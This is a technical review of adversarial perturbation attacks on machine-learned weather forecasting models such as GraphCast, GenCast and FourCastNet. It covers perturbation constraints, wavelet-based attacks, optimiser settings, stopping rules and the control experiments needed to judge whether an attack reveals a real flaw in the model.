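Learned weather models' ordinary forecasts aren't perfectly balanced either. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) reports that Pangu-Weather's wind and geopotential become less consistent with each other as lead time grows. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes similar departures from balance in the winds of AI-generated storms, especially near the centre. A tester should therefore compare the imbalance in an attacked forecast with that in the ordinary one.

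The tester can also avoid much of the imbalance in the input. For their other disturbances, Hakim and Masanam used regression to find how every variable normally changes when pressure or height changes at one point. An attack could combine a few hundred of these patterns, with the optimiser choosing only the strength of each. If the attack still succeeded, the objection would be much weaker.

### Softening the edges

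A mask with a hard border can create a sudden jump in the initial state. Data assimilation spreads the effect of each observation over neighbouring points, so a perturbation that stops abruptly at the edge of a rectangle is a poor model of an analysis error.

WAAPO discourages such jumps with a penalty on total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring grid points. For each variable and time step, the penalty is:

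0.01 · max(0, TV(field) − τ)

The limit τ is the variable's average total variation over a five-day forecast. The penalty applies to the weather fields, not to δ, in the starting state and at every forecast step except the last. In the published maps, the perturbation is a coarse, obvious patch without the penalty and more diffuse with it.

Restricting total variation mainly limits speckle. For two-metre temperature, τ is about 27,900. Independent random changes of 0.59 standard deviations at each point in the patch would add about 80,000 to the total variation, while a uniform change of the same size would add only about 600, all at the border.

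Total variation does not favour a gradual border over a sharp one, because a drop from 1 to 0 adds 1 to the total whether it takes one grid step or ten. A tester who wants a gradual border should penalise squared differences instead. The same drop then adds 1 if it happens in a single step, but only 0.1 if it is spread over ten steps of 0.1.

Another option is a soft mask, whose values fall gradually from 1 to 0. The mask should multiply the size limit at each point. If it multiplied the whole perturbation δ after every step, as a hard mask does, a mask value of 0.5 would halve everything accumulated so far each time, and δ at that point could never grow beyond the size of one step.

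Cyc-Attack multiplies each step by a distance weight, so the perturbation grows more slowly farther from the two tracks. The clipping limit is the same everywhere, so a point with a weight of 0.1 can still reach it, but needs ten times as many steps as a point with a weight of 1.

Deng and colleagues also smooth the gradient with a Gaussian filter when they perturb GraphCast's input. The filter replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and its width varies by variable. In the case they plot, Hurricane Irene, the changes to pressure and geopotential were smoother and generally smaller than those to wind. They don't report a run without the filter, so its contribution is unknown.

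To keep the gradual slope that smoothing creates, the program has to smooth after PGD takes the sign of the gradient. For example, smoothing the gradient 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives 0, 2, 4, 2, 0. If PGD then takes the sign, the step becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and loses the slope.

### FABLE's wavelet bands

FABLE restricts the perturbation by scale instead of by place. Deng and colleagues divide the input into blocks of two time steps by two rows by two columns, and apply a Haar wavelet transform to each. The transform replaces the block's eight values with eight sums and differences. Take these temperatures in °C:

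| | Northwest | Northeast | Southwest | Southeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time step | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Second time step | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |

Each coefficient adds some of the values, subtracts the others and divides by √8. Its three letters stand for time, longitude and latitude, with L for a sum and H for a difference:

| Band | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
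| LLL | Overall level | 108/√8 | 38.2 |
| HLL | First time step minus second | (52 − 56)/√8 | −1.4 |
| LHL | West minus east | (50 − 58)/√8 | −2.8 |
| LLH | North minus south | (46 − 62)/√8 | −5.7 |
| LHH, HLH, HHL, HHH | Combined differences | 0/√8 | 0 |

The inverse transform recovers the temperatures exactly. Increasing LLL by √8, or about 2.8, raises all eight temperatures by 1 °C. Increasing HHH by the same amount raises four and lowers the other four by 1 °C in a three-dimensional chequerboard pattern, so the block's average stays the same.

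FABLE's optimiser changes the coefficients and minimises:

RMS distance from the target forecast + λ Σ ω_b · ‖change in band b‖

The weight ω_b is 0.8 for bands with one H, 0.5 for bands with two and 0.2 for HHH, so fine-grained changes are penalized least. The constant λ is 0.000001. The program also clips the reconstructed input to within 2.5 standard deviations of the original, or about 53 K for the global temperature data.

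It is unclear whether FABLE perturbs the LLL band. Deng and colleagues attribute the method's low running time to leaving that band unperturbed, but their published algorithm updates all eight bands. If the code does the same, it allows the broad changes they want to avoid without a penalty, since LLL has none. Anyone reusing the method should check whether the code freezes LLL.

Two theorems give weak support to the preference for fine bands. The first states that changing the fine coefficients keeps the input closer to the original than changing the coarse ones, provided the fine changes are smaller. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because equal changes to the coarsest band (LLL) and the finest band (HHH) have the same Euclidean size. The second concerns the largest possible change in correlation over time, but its proof compares two upper bounds without showing that either can be reached.

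### What FABLE measured

Deng and colleagues score each attack on five measures, including the total absolute forecast error inside the target region, the same total outside it, and closeness, which is the size of the input change. They define closeness as a sum, but the reported values must be averages per input value, because the fast gradient sign method scores exactly 0.1000 on both temperature datasets, although their inputs differ in size.

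The other two measures show how far the attack disturbs patterns in the input. For spatial correlation they use Moran's I:

I = (N/W) · Σ w_ij (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

N is the number of points, x̄ is the mean of their values, w_ij is one divided by the distance between points i and j, and W is the sum of these weights. The statistic I is high when nearby points have similar values. The measure of correlation over time compares the series at each point with a delayed copy of itself. Both scores give the average absolute difference between the original and altered inputs.

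Two of the four datasets are regional and contain daily temperature and rainfall at 1,320 points in North America. A network called CLCRN predicts these values 12 days ahead. The other two datasets are global and contain temperature and incoming solar radiation on a 5.625° grid. For these, the attacked model is the small retrained FourCastNet. Solar radiation is a poor test of weather forecasting because astronomy determines how much arrives at the top of the atmosphere.

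The table compares FABLE with PGD and with ALA, which uses the Adam optimiser. Lower is better in every column.

| Data | Method | Error in target | Error outside | Input change | Spatial difference | Temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | FABLE | 3.05 | 21.6 | 0.0087 | 0.0018 | 0.029 |
| | ALA | 0.63 | 14.5 | 0.0207 | 0.0019 | 0.074 |
| | PGD | 0.69 | 36.6 | 0.0210 | 0.0019 | 0.079 |
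| Global solar radiation | FABLE | 3.87 | 34.1 | 0.0024 | 0.0003 | 0.022 |
| | ALA | 1.52 | 40.4 | 0.0050 | 0.0004 | 0.021 |
| | PGD | 1.62 | 84.5 | 0.0128 | 0.0004 | 0.025 |
| North American temperature | FABLE | 0.37 | 1.3 | 0.0140 | 0.0624 | 0.029 |
| | ALA | 0.36 | 2.4 | 0.0149 | 0.0462 | 0.035 |
| | PGD | 0.41 | 9.7 | 0.0348 | 0.0661 | 0.104 |
| North American rainfall | FABLE | 69.4 | 60.9 | 0.0454 | 0.0185 | 0.027 |
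| | ALA | 63.0 | 146.8 | 0.1258 | 0.0347 | 0.052 |
| | PGD | 63.0 | 144.0 | 0.2670 | 0.0763 | 0.080 |

FABLE changed the input least in all four cases. For global temperature, its average input change was about 0.18 K, compared with 0.44 K for ALA. Deng and colleagues also write that FABLE consistently had less effect outside the target, but for global temperature ALA had less effect there and also came closer to the requested values inside the target. If the target region includes all nine points and 12 time steps, FABLE missed by about 0.6 K on average and ALA by 0.1 K. Both errors are small compared with the requested shift of 9 to 10 K at the centre.

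The rainfall attack is less convincing. FABLE's error in the target was no better than the 69.0 that Deng and colleagues got by trying random noise and keeping the best result. They don't report the error without an attack, so it's unclear how far any method moved the rain forecast.

Deng and colleagues rank FABLE first overall because it came first in 11 of 20 comparisons. Eight of those 11 concerned the input, and none was for accuracy in the target. The spatial score also differs little between methods on global temperature, probably because the contrast between warm tropics and cold poles dominates Moran's I.

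FABLE's advantage seems to come more from its penalty than from its wavelets. In a separate test on North American temperature, the input change was 0.0301 without the penalty (λ = 0), about twice ALA's in the main comparison, and 0.0135 with the usual λ. Raising λ tenfold from there cut the input change to 0.0025, while the error rose by only 17% in the target and fell by 14% outside it. Using smoother wavelets than Haar had little effect on the size of the input change and increased the error outside the target. A fairer comparison would give ALA a simple penalty on perturbation size and compare the two methods at the same input change.

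### Fine scales in a global rollout

The physical scale of FABLE's finest band depends on the grid. At 5.625°, neighbouring points are up to 630 km apart, so even this band contains differences between large weather systems. At 0.25°, it would contain differences over 28 km or less. To reach comparable scales on the 0.25° grid, a tester would have to apply the transform repeatedly to the LLL band, for five or six levels in total.

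FABLE's global tests also involve no rollout, because the retrained FourCastNet predicts all 12 time steps at once. In a rollout, the model may remove fine-scale changes early on, as Vonich and Hakim warn. When such noise built up in the assimilation tests by Slivinski and colleagues, its energy didn't pass to larger scales. Either way, fine-scale changes would do little to move a storm several days later. In GraphCast, a penalty that favours fine bands could therefore push the perturbation into the scales where it has least effect.

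Neither experiment used optimised perturbations, which might exploit fine-scale sensitivities that noise does not reveal. A tester could check this by confining δ to one band at a time, keeping its Euclidean size the same, and comparing the effects on the forecast after six hours and after two days.

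## Running the optimisation

The search for a perturbation is a short loop. Here x stands for the archived input state or states:

```
δ = 0
repeat N times:
    draw new random noise, if the model uses any
    roll out the forecast from x + δ
    compute the attack loss from the forecast
    if the loss is the lowest so far, save δ
    backpropagate to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ
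    set g to zero wherever the mask forbids changes
    δ = δ − step size × direction(g)
    project δ back inside the mask and the budget
roll out the unmodified model from x and from x + saved δ
score both forecasts and measure the saved δ
```

The rollout inside the optimisation loop can use approximations, such as running GenCast with two noise levels or replacing the cyclone tracker with a surrogate. The two rollouts at the end test the attack, so they must be run without such approximations.

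The tester should measure δ after the last projection. FABLE's published algorithm clips the input at the start of each iteration and then updates it, so the input it returns has been updated once since the last clip and could slightly exceed the limit. Vonich and Hakim, who used the same kind of loop to improve GraphCast's forecasts, report results only for the clipped starting states.

### Step rules

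The step rule uses the gradient to set the direction of each step. The invented example below has three temperature values and three humidity values, and the humidity gradients are 100 times smaller. Each row gives the change in units of the step size.

| Rule | Temperature | Humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, for reference | 6, 0, −3 | 0.06, 0, −0.03 |
| Plain gradient descent | −6, 0, 3 | −0.06, 0, 0.03 |
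| Sign step | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Normalised per variable | −1.34, 0.27, 1.07 | −1.34, 0.27, 1.07 |
| Adam, first iteration | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

Plain gradient descent barely changes the humidity, so it suits weather fields badly unless all variables have gradients of similar size.

Sign steps suit a budget that limits each value separately, but they move a value with almost no influence on the target as far as one that matters. Once a value reaches its best setting, it also keeps jumping back and forth across it by one step, so the step size has to be small or shrink during the run.

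Per-variable normalisation subtracts the mean of each variable's gradient and divides the result by that gradient's standard deviation. This keeps the gradient's spatial pattern and gives every variable a step of the same overall size, which suits a limit on each variable's standard deviation.

Adam keeps two running averages for each input value, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m → β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

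v → β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient (m) and its square (v). After correcting both for starting at zero, it moves each value by the step size times m/√v. A value whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about the step size each time, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves. Adam is a good choice for long runs on deterministic models, especially when the loss includes penalties of very different sizes.

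All these steps should be in standardised units. GraphCast takes its inputs in physical units and standardises them internally. A sign step of 0.01 in physical units would change sea-level pressure by a negligible 0.01 Pa, but specific humidity by 0.01 kg/kg, more than most air contains.

### Momentum with a cosine schedule

For GenCast, Imgrund and colleagues combine normalised gradients with momentum, a running average like Adam's m. Each GenCast gradient depends on the random noise drawn in that iteration. Momentum with β = 0.9, a common choice, keeps the part of the gradient that all draws share and, if the draws are independent, reduces the random part to about a quarter of its size.

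The step size at iteration i follows a cosine curve:

αᵢ = ε/N + ½(2ε − ε/N)(1 + cos((i − 1)π/N))

With N = 50, the step size falls from 2ε, twice the budget, to about 0.02ε. The early steps can cross the whole permitted range, and the late ones make fine adjustments.

The published algorithm divides the step size by (1 − β)ⁱ, which is probably a misprint for the usual correction, 1 − βⁱ. With β = 0.9, the printed formula would multiply the tenth step by ten billion, and the projection would then discard nearly everything the search had accumulated. The usual correction would multiply that step by only 1.5. The formula needs checking against the code.

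The algorithm also normalises the gradient with the same formula as the budget, which scales it down when its standard deviation is above 1 but doesn't scale it up when it is below 1. In the invented example, the humidity steps would stay at −0.05, 0.01 and 0.04. The gradient of a single wind speed with respect to millions of inputs is probably far below 1 almost everywhere, so the printed rule would hardly normalise it. A new implementation would need to rescale in both directions.

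The value of ε also sets the step size. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* reran the attack with ε = 0.07 in normalised units, following the original code. If those units are standard deviations of the background error, this value matches reading "0.25% noise" as a 0.25% rise in the total standard deviation.

### Published settings

| Attack | Model | Lead time | Optimiser | Step size | Iterations | Hardware |
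|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAAPO | FourCastNet | 24 hours | Adam | 0.01 | 1,000 | Not stated |
| Imgrund and colleagues | GenCast, 1° | 2 days in the main tests | Momentum, cosine schedule | 2ε falling to 0.02ε | 50 | Four NVIDIA A40 cards |
| FABLE | Retrained FourCastNet; CLCRN | 3 days; 12 days | Adam on wavelet coefficients | 0.0025 to 0.005 | 1,000 to 2,000 | One NVIDIA L4 card (timing test) |
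| Cyc-Attack, editing the forecast | Surrogate for the tracker | 3 or 9.5 days | Weighted sign steps | 0.01 | Up to 1,000 | One NVIDIA A100 card |
| Cyc-Attack, changing the input | GraphCast, 1° | 9.5 days | Weighted sign steps, smoothed gradient | Not stated | Up to 1,000 in each of two stages | One NVIDIA A100 card |

WAAPO's printed algorithm shows plain gradient descent, but Arif and colleagues used Adam in the experiments.

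With sign steps, a value can move by at most the step size times the number of iterations. FABLE's step size is 2ε/N, a rule that Deng and colleagues took from the wind-power attack and applied to every method they compared. This rule lets a sign attack move a value by up to 2ε, just enough to cross its permitted range. Cyc-Attack's forecast edits can move a value by up to 10 standard deviations, which is also the clipping limit. If a tester raises the budget but keeps the step size and the number of iterations the same, the search may be unable to reach the new limit.

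Attacking the small FourCastNet in the FABLE study takes little compute. In the timing test, which used batches of 30 cases, 500 iterations took 113 seconds with FABLE and about 150 seconds with PGD or ALA. Peak memory was about half a gigabyte.

### Spikes in the loss

The exploding gradients in WAAPO's single-variable test showed up as a spiky loss instead of a smooth fall. Arif and colleagues fixed this by clipping the gradient's norm and adjusting the step size during the run. Clipping rescales the whole gradient if its Euclidean norm exceeds a limit c:

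g → g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

They don't give the limit or the schedule, and they introduced both changes together, so it isn't clear how much each one helped.

A single gradient spike can disturb Adam for a long time. Suppose a value's gradient has been steady at 1 and jumps to 100 for one iteration. With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam's running average of the squared gradient, v, rises from 1 to 11. Over the next few dozen iterations, the spike alone moves the value by about 30 ordinary steps. After that, the value moves at less than a third of its normal speed, and 1,000 iterations later it is still at less than half, so an early spike can affect the whole of a 1,000-iteration run.

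The tester should apply the mask before clipping. Otherwise the norm includes gradients for values that the attack can't change, and a spike in one of them shrinks the useful part of the gradient.

### Stopping too early

A search can also stop too early. In the cyclone study, Deng and colleagues stop an attack when the loss hasn't changed significantly for 15 iterations. An error in the surrogate can trigger this rule too soon, which the calibration mask is meant to prevent. When this happens, the surrogate loss is low but TempestExtremes finds no matching track. Running TempestExtremes about every 50 iterations would reveal the problem during the search.

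FABLE stops when its loss is stable to four decimal places. The loss is a root mean square over all 24,576 forecast values, so large errors at a few points hardly affect it. If the reported errors for global temperature are spread evenly, the final loss is only about 0.002 for FABLE and 0.0007 for ALA. A search could therefore stop while it is still improving slowly.

The formula for the other attacks does not divide by the number of values. If the code follows it, the same stopping rule was about 157 times as strict for those attacks, which may partly explain why FABLE ended further from its target. A safer rule would monitor the error inside the target region.

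If a model uses random noise, the loss rises and falls even when δ stays the same. If the tester fixes the noise to get a smooth curve, the optimiser can find a perturbation that works only for that noise, so the loss is low during the search but the effect shrinks on new forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues avoid this by drawing new noise levels and new noise in every iteration. The lowest loss in a single iteration may still be due to chance, so a tester can choose which δ to save by comparing candidates on a separate, fixed set of draws, then use new draws for the final score.

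### Interpreting a plateau

Sometimes the loss levels off far above its goal. The target may be unreachable, or the optimiser may be too weak to reach it. For example, Cyc-Attack failed to reach the most distant track for Hurricane Zeta. Deng and colleagues attribute this failure to the budget or to GraphCast itself, but their search may also have stopped too soon.

Restarts help to separate these explanations. The tester reruns the attack from several random perturbations within the budget and compares the final losses. The published algorithms for WAAPO, FABLE and the GenCast attack all start from zero perturbation, so rerunning them unchanged on a deterministic model would only repeat the first result. The tester can also relax the budget and allow enough iterations to use it.

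| Final loss after restarts | With a much larger budget | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Varies widely | Any result | The optimiser gets stuck, so the best run is only a lower limit on what is possible |
| Nearly the same | Reaches the target | The original budget was too small for this search |
| Nearly the same | Still fails | The target is out of reach, or the gradient is faulty |

The last row needs one more test, with a target known to be reachable. The tester takes a perturbation from an attack that succeeded elsewhere, scales it to fit the budget, adds it to the current input and runs the forecast. That forecast becomes the new target, and the search starts again from zero. If the optimiser can't come close to the new target, the search is at fault. Reaching it makes it more likely that the original target is out of reach, but doesn't prove it.

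A larger budget should never give a worse result, because it allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If it does give a worse result, the optimiser is failing. Starting the larger search from the solution found with the smaller budget usually solves this.

### Searching without gradients

A tester without gradients can estimate them from queries. The estimate takes the same two-sided difference that can check a backpropagated gradient, over a short distance h, and multiplies it by the random direction u:

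g ≈ [A(δ + hu) − A(δ − hu)] / 2h · u

Deng and colleagues tried the query-based method RGE on ten major storms. It changed the finished forecasts rather than GraphCast's input, and it ran for about 1.5 hours on one T4 graphics card without clearly converging. It matched no targets, and every remaining track counted as a false alarm. An attack that changed nothing would score the same in a forecast with one storm, yet RGE's average change to the forecast was about 90 times as large as Cyc-Attack's.

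The gradient methods needed about three seconds per iteration and did converge. At that speed, 1,000 iterations take 50 minutes, so computing time alone doesn't explain the difference. A single random direction gives very little information about the gradient. If the attack can change three fields at every grid point over 38 steps, δ has about 7.4 million values, and the cosine similarity between a one-direction estimate and the true gradient is typically about 0.0004. Raising it to 0.1 would require averaging over about 74,000 directions, with two queries for each.

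It is also unclear whether RGE queried the black box or the surrogate. The paper presents such methods as a way to attack a black box directly, but according to its settings, every method used the surrogate. The tracker's all-or-nothing output would make a direct attack even harder.

The result is therefore good evidence against querying with millions of free values, but not against all query methods. If the tester builds δ from 300 fixed weather patterns and optimises only their strengths, 600 forecasts give a complete gradient. That would be practical for a closed model on archived data, though it could miss perturbations outside those patterns.

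### Weak attacks and false robustness

Researchers working on image classifiers have often mistaken a failed attack for a robust model. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) recounts how they often tested new defences with the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and how attacks tailored to those defences later broke them. One cause is gradient masking, in which the attack gets a wrong or useless gradient even though harmful perturbations exist. Another is a badly configured attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists too few iterations, unsuitable step sizes and the wrong loss as ways to overestimate a defence.

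More recently, *Busting the Paper Ballot* found classifiers for voting data that were so confident that rounding reduced their gradients to exactly zero. A different loss solved this. A rainfall attack can have a similar problem if the program replaces negative rainfall with zero before computing the loss, because every dry point then has a zero gradient. Using the unclipped values during the search avoids this.

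*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes a case closer to GenCast. Some defences use a diffusion model to clean images before classifying them. The software for testing these defences computed wrong gradients through the diffusion steps. The review finds that no single procedure yet covers both deterministic and random models, among other settings.

To check defences that compress images, *Keep It Real* (2025) replaces the gradient with random noise. Against one defence, the attack did about as well with noise, which suggests that the real gradient was of little use. The rainfall results in the FABLE study are uncomfortably similar, since PGD's error in the target region was only about 9% below that of random noise. But the error fell as the budget grew, so the gradients carried some information.

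In the FABLE study, the single-step fast gradient sign method steered global temperature forecasts much less precisely than PGD. It left about 31 times PGD's error in the target region and about 80 times its error outside, although its average input change was almost five times as large. A tester who had tried only the single-step attack could have concluded that no one could steer this model's forecasts precisely.

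## Judging what a successful attack shows

A weak search can miss a vulnerability, but a successful one is also easy to misread. A perturbed forecast that reaches its false target shows only that this perturbation works on this model from this starting state. Any broader claim needs controls that show how far the forecast moves for other reasons, and evidence about whether the sensitivity comes from the network or reflects the atmosphere's own sensitivity.

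### Random noise as a control

The simplest control adds random noise to the same starting state. The noise should match the perturbation's root mean square (RMS) size in each variable and at each pressure level, and stay inside the same mask. If it moves the forecast about as far as the attack does, the optimisation contributed little. Imgrund and colleagues compare their attack on GenCast with two earlier attacks, but not with random noise.

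Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a control in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, which tests the NVIDIA model that other studies call SFNO. They took the ERA5 state for 13 September 2018, when Florence was nearing the US coast, and added independent noise to all 73 variables at every grid point. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 2% to 50% of each variable's own standard deviation. They made 30 forecasts of 84 hours at each noise level and tracked the storm by its lowest sea-level pressure.

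The average track error stayed low with up to 10% noise and rose from 20% onwards. Even at 50%, the storm moved in roughly the right direction. If the standard deviation of two-metre temperature was close to the 21 K in the FABLE data, 10% noise changed each value by about 2 K. That is 30 to 40 times the estimated RMS temperature change in the strongest attacks on GenCast. This suggests that the pattern of a perturbation matters far more than its size, but the two tests used different models and measured different things. Confirming it would require both results from the same model and date.

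Independent noise is also a weak control, because learned models remove fine-grained noise quickly. Lizerbram and colleagues started some forecasts from entirely random states. Within 84 hours, the sea-level pressure maps looked smooth and coherent, although surface pressure kept much of its randomness and some humidity values stayed below zero. An optimised perturbation may be much smoother than random noise and survive for that reason alone.

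A stricter control keeps the perturbation's pattern and changes only how it lines up with the weather. For Cyclone Xynthia, Baño-Medina and colleagues took a perturbation computed from SFNO's gradients and moved it 20° west, or 20° west and 25° north. The moved perturbations hardly changed the forecast. Adding the original perturbation to the starting state for another date would serve the same purpose.

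In the Florence test, noise with a non-zero average made the forecasts nonsensical within a few steps. Lizerbram and colleagues suspect that the bias upsets the model's standardisation. But they set the bias as a percentage of each variable's mean, not of its standard deviation. Even a 2% bias shifts sea-level pressure by about 20 hPa everywhere on the globe, so this result doesn't show that small biases are dangerous.

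An ensemble can also provide a control if the tester uses comparable statistics. Whittaker and Di Luca report that the largest temperature change in their optimised heatwave runs was about 5 K, compared with 7.6 K in their 75-member ensemble. But the ensemble figure is the largest change in any of 75 runs, and a single run would usually have a smaller maximum. It would be fairer to compare RMS changes for individual runs.

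### Ordinary forecast error and changes elsewhere

An attack's effect can be much larger than that of random noise and still be no larger than the model's ordinary error. The Xynthia perturbation changed the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay by up to 70 m²/s² in a 36-hour forecast. In the same area, the RMS error was 58 m²/s² for SFNO's ordinary forecast and 82 m²/s² for ECMWF's conventional forecast, so the perturbation's peak effect was about as large as a typical error. The GenCast attacks, by contrast, raised temperatures by an average of 24.6 °C, far more than any normal error in a two-day forecast.

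Forecasts can also be biased without an attack. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* compares forecasts of the storms that hit the UK in February 2020. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the average of ECMWF's conventional ensemble all tended to make the storms too weak, especially more than five to seven days ahead. A perturbed seven-day forecast may therefore show a weaker storm than the one that occurred even if the attack had no effect. Rice University reports that two AI models also tended to make the inner cores of cyclones too large. A tester should measure the attack's effect against the unperturbed forecast, then give that forecast's own error for comparison.

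In a long enough forecast, almost any perturbation changes the forecast everywhere, so some change outside the target is normal. The tester can compare it with the change that random noise of equal size causes there. Reporting both the average absolute change and the RMS change helps, because the RMS gives more weight to large local changes. If the average is high and the RMS only moderate, the attack has made many small changes across the globe.

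### Many cases and an independent tracker

A single case can lead to the wrong conclusion. Vonich and Hakim first optimised GraphCast's starting state for the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. The adjusted state improved Pangu-Weather's ten-day forecast about as much as GraphCast's, which suggested that GraphCast's own errors had little to do with the improvement. They then repeated the experiment for 732 start times. The adjusted states cut the day-four error by an average of 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse.

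An average over few cases also needs an interval. Deng and colleagues use a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the tested storms thousands of times and measures how much the result varies. When they edited finished forecasts, Cyc-Attack's detection rate was 0.557 ± 0.079 on the larger set of storms and 0.750 ± 0.206 on the ten major storms.

No interval is given for the attack on GraphCast's input, the result most informative about the weather model. If its rate of 0.647 means 11 of 17 tracks, a standard 95% interval runs from about 41% to 83%. Even that is probably too narrow, because tracks from the same forecast aren't independent. The 219 rain events in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* may not be independent either. The study selected grid points where rainfall exceeded a threshold, so one storm may account for several events. Resampling whole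 storms would allow for this.

Cyclone tests also need a tracker that played no part in the optimisation. Deng and colleagues score their attacks with TempestExtremes, which is better than scoring them with the surrogate. But the surrogate was trained to imitate TempestExtremes, so the perturbation may exploit the thresholds TempestExtremes uses. They mention two other trackers, CyTrack and TROPHY. If one of these also found the storm on the false path, it would be much clearer that the forecast storm had moved.

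### Steering a physical model

An attack that passes all these controls may still not reveal a flaw in the network. Small differences in the starting state also grow in the real atmosphere, and a good model has to reproduce that growth. The attack exposes a flaw only if the model responds in a way the atmosphere wouldn't.

Researchers have also steered physics-based models. *Maximizing simulated tropical cyclone intensity with action minimization* (2019) uses the adjoint of WRF, a conventional weather model, to search for changes in wind, temperature, moisture and pressure that strengthen a simulated cyclone. So an optimiser's ability to steer a forecast isn't evidence that the model is flawed. The size of the response and whether another model responds in the same way are more informative.

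Published averages are a poor guide to how large the response is relative to the perturbation. At the largest budget, the GenCast attack's average temperature rise at the target was 350 to 500 times the estimated RMS change in the starting temperature, which seems implausible for real weather. But if the optimiser had put the whole temperature change into 100 grid points, the rise would be 14 to 19 times the RMS change at those points. Changes to wind, humidity and other variables also contributed to the rise. To judge whether the growth is physically possible, a reader needs a map of the perturbation δ for each variable.

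### Cyclone Xynthia and the physics-based gradient

Baño-Medina and colleagues found that SFNO's 36-hour gradients for Cyclone Xynthia matched those from the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model. This match is the best evidence that a learned model's sensitivity can reflect atmospheric physics.

In both models, the most important feature was a filament of moist air about 40 km wide inside an atmospheric river, a long band of water vapour that stretched from the Azores towards Iberia. Both maps also have an S-shaped pattern in the north-south wind west of Portugal. When the researchers lengthened the SFNO forecast from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitive areas moved west, which makes physical sense because the weather there travels east.

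They then built a perturbation from SFNO's gradient, with changes of at most about 1 K and 1 m/s, which is typical of errors in an analysis. Adding it strengthened the storm's wind, and subtracting it weakened the wind by a similar amount. The effect followed the storm and left the weather elsewhere unchanged. An extra 70 m²/s² of kinetic energy would raise the wind to about 23 m/s where the ordinary forecast had 20 m/s (200 m²/s²). The strongest attacks on GenCast raised the wind by 30.7 m/s on average, though over two days and after 50 rounds of optimisation.

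According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, the match between the two sets of gradients indicates that SFNO has learned somewhat realistic dynamics, even if its sensitivities are smoother than the physical model's. But the comparison is by eye and covers one storm, and the two models used different starting data, grids and measures of humidity. The models also behaved differently, with SFNO depending heavily on geopotential and showing smaller changes in surface pressure than COAMPS. SFNO was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere. Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this sensitivity and suspect a spurious correlation.

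A weak spurious sensitivity does little harm on a gradient map, but an attack can amplify it. Sign steps ignore the size of the gradient, so they would change the spurious region high in the atmosphere as much as the moist filament. After dozens of steps, much of the perturbation's effect could come from features that have no counterpart in the atmosphere. The Xynthia result is good evidence that the gradient initially points in a mostly physical direction, but much weaker evidence of where a long optimisation ends.

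### The same starting state in a second model

A more direct test is to add the finished perturbation to another model's input. If the perturbation exploits a real sensitivity, the second model should respond similarly. Vonich and Hakim's adjustments to the analysis improved forecasts much less in Pangu-Weather than in GraphCast. They conclude that the adjustments partly corrected the analysis and partly compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

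The gap probably overstates how much of the improvement is specific to GraphCast. Pangu-Weather takes only the later of the two adjusted states, and it has no inputs for vertical velocity or rainfall. Vonich and Hakim also had to interpolate the states from a 1° grid to a 0.25° grid, which adds errors. A tester can estimate the effect of these differences by restoring the earlier state and the missing variables to their original values in GraphCast's input, interpolating the rest to the finer grid and back, and measuring how much of GraphCast's improvement remains.

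Vonich and Hakim also consider whether their method is a kind of adversarial attack, and give several reasons for thinking it less prone to the problem. They argue that it reduces the forecast error, whereas adversarial attacks increase it. This argument is weak, because a targeted attack also minimises the forecast's distance to a target, but the target is a false forecast. They also argue that the average adjustment makes physical sense because it strengthens the tropical overturning circulation. But adding that average to every starting state improved the forecasts by only 1% to 2%. Nearly all of the benefit came from adjustments specific to each date, and the average provides little evidence about whether those are physical.

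Their argument about the length of the forecast is stronger. The forecast from each adjusted state had to reproduce 56 successive global states over 14 days, which would be hard to do by exploiting a quirk of the network that works at only one place and time. Most attacks have a much narrower target, such as high wind at a single grid point two days ahead, so they are more likely to succeed through such a quirk.

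### Separating the two kinds of error

In their November 2026 study, Vonich and Hakim tried to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model. They optimised both GraphCast's starting state and its weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to add a small correction to the weights. Over 36 start dates, changing only the starting state cut the ten-day forecast loss by 79%, changing only the weights cut it by 76%, and changing both cut it by 80%. Since all three fit the weather about equally well, a good fit can't show which kind of error the optimiser has corrected.

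They then used Pangu-Weather to check each change to the starting state. At each iteration, the program kept the change only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. If it improved only GraphCast's, the program discarded it and changed GraphCast's weights instead. The table shows how much the resulting starting states, used without the changed weights, reduced the error in the height of the 500 hPa level.

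| Starting states | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

The gap between the models shrank from 64 to 10 percentage points. When GraphCast also used the changed weights, its error fell by 75%, so the changed weights accounted for most of the lost improvement. This suggests that more than half of GraphCast's original gain came from compensating for its own errors. The exact share is uncertain because the referee, which accepted only 17% of the proposed changes in the first half of the search and 10% in the second, may have rejected some real corrections along with the spurious ones.

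Agreement between two models isn't proof either. Adversarial perturbations for image classifiers sometimes transfer from one network to another. Vonich and Hakim warn that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather may share errors, and that biases in ERA5 could affect both. They recommend checks against independent observations and further models.

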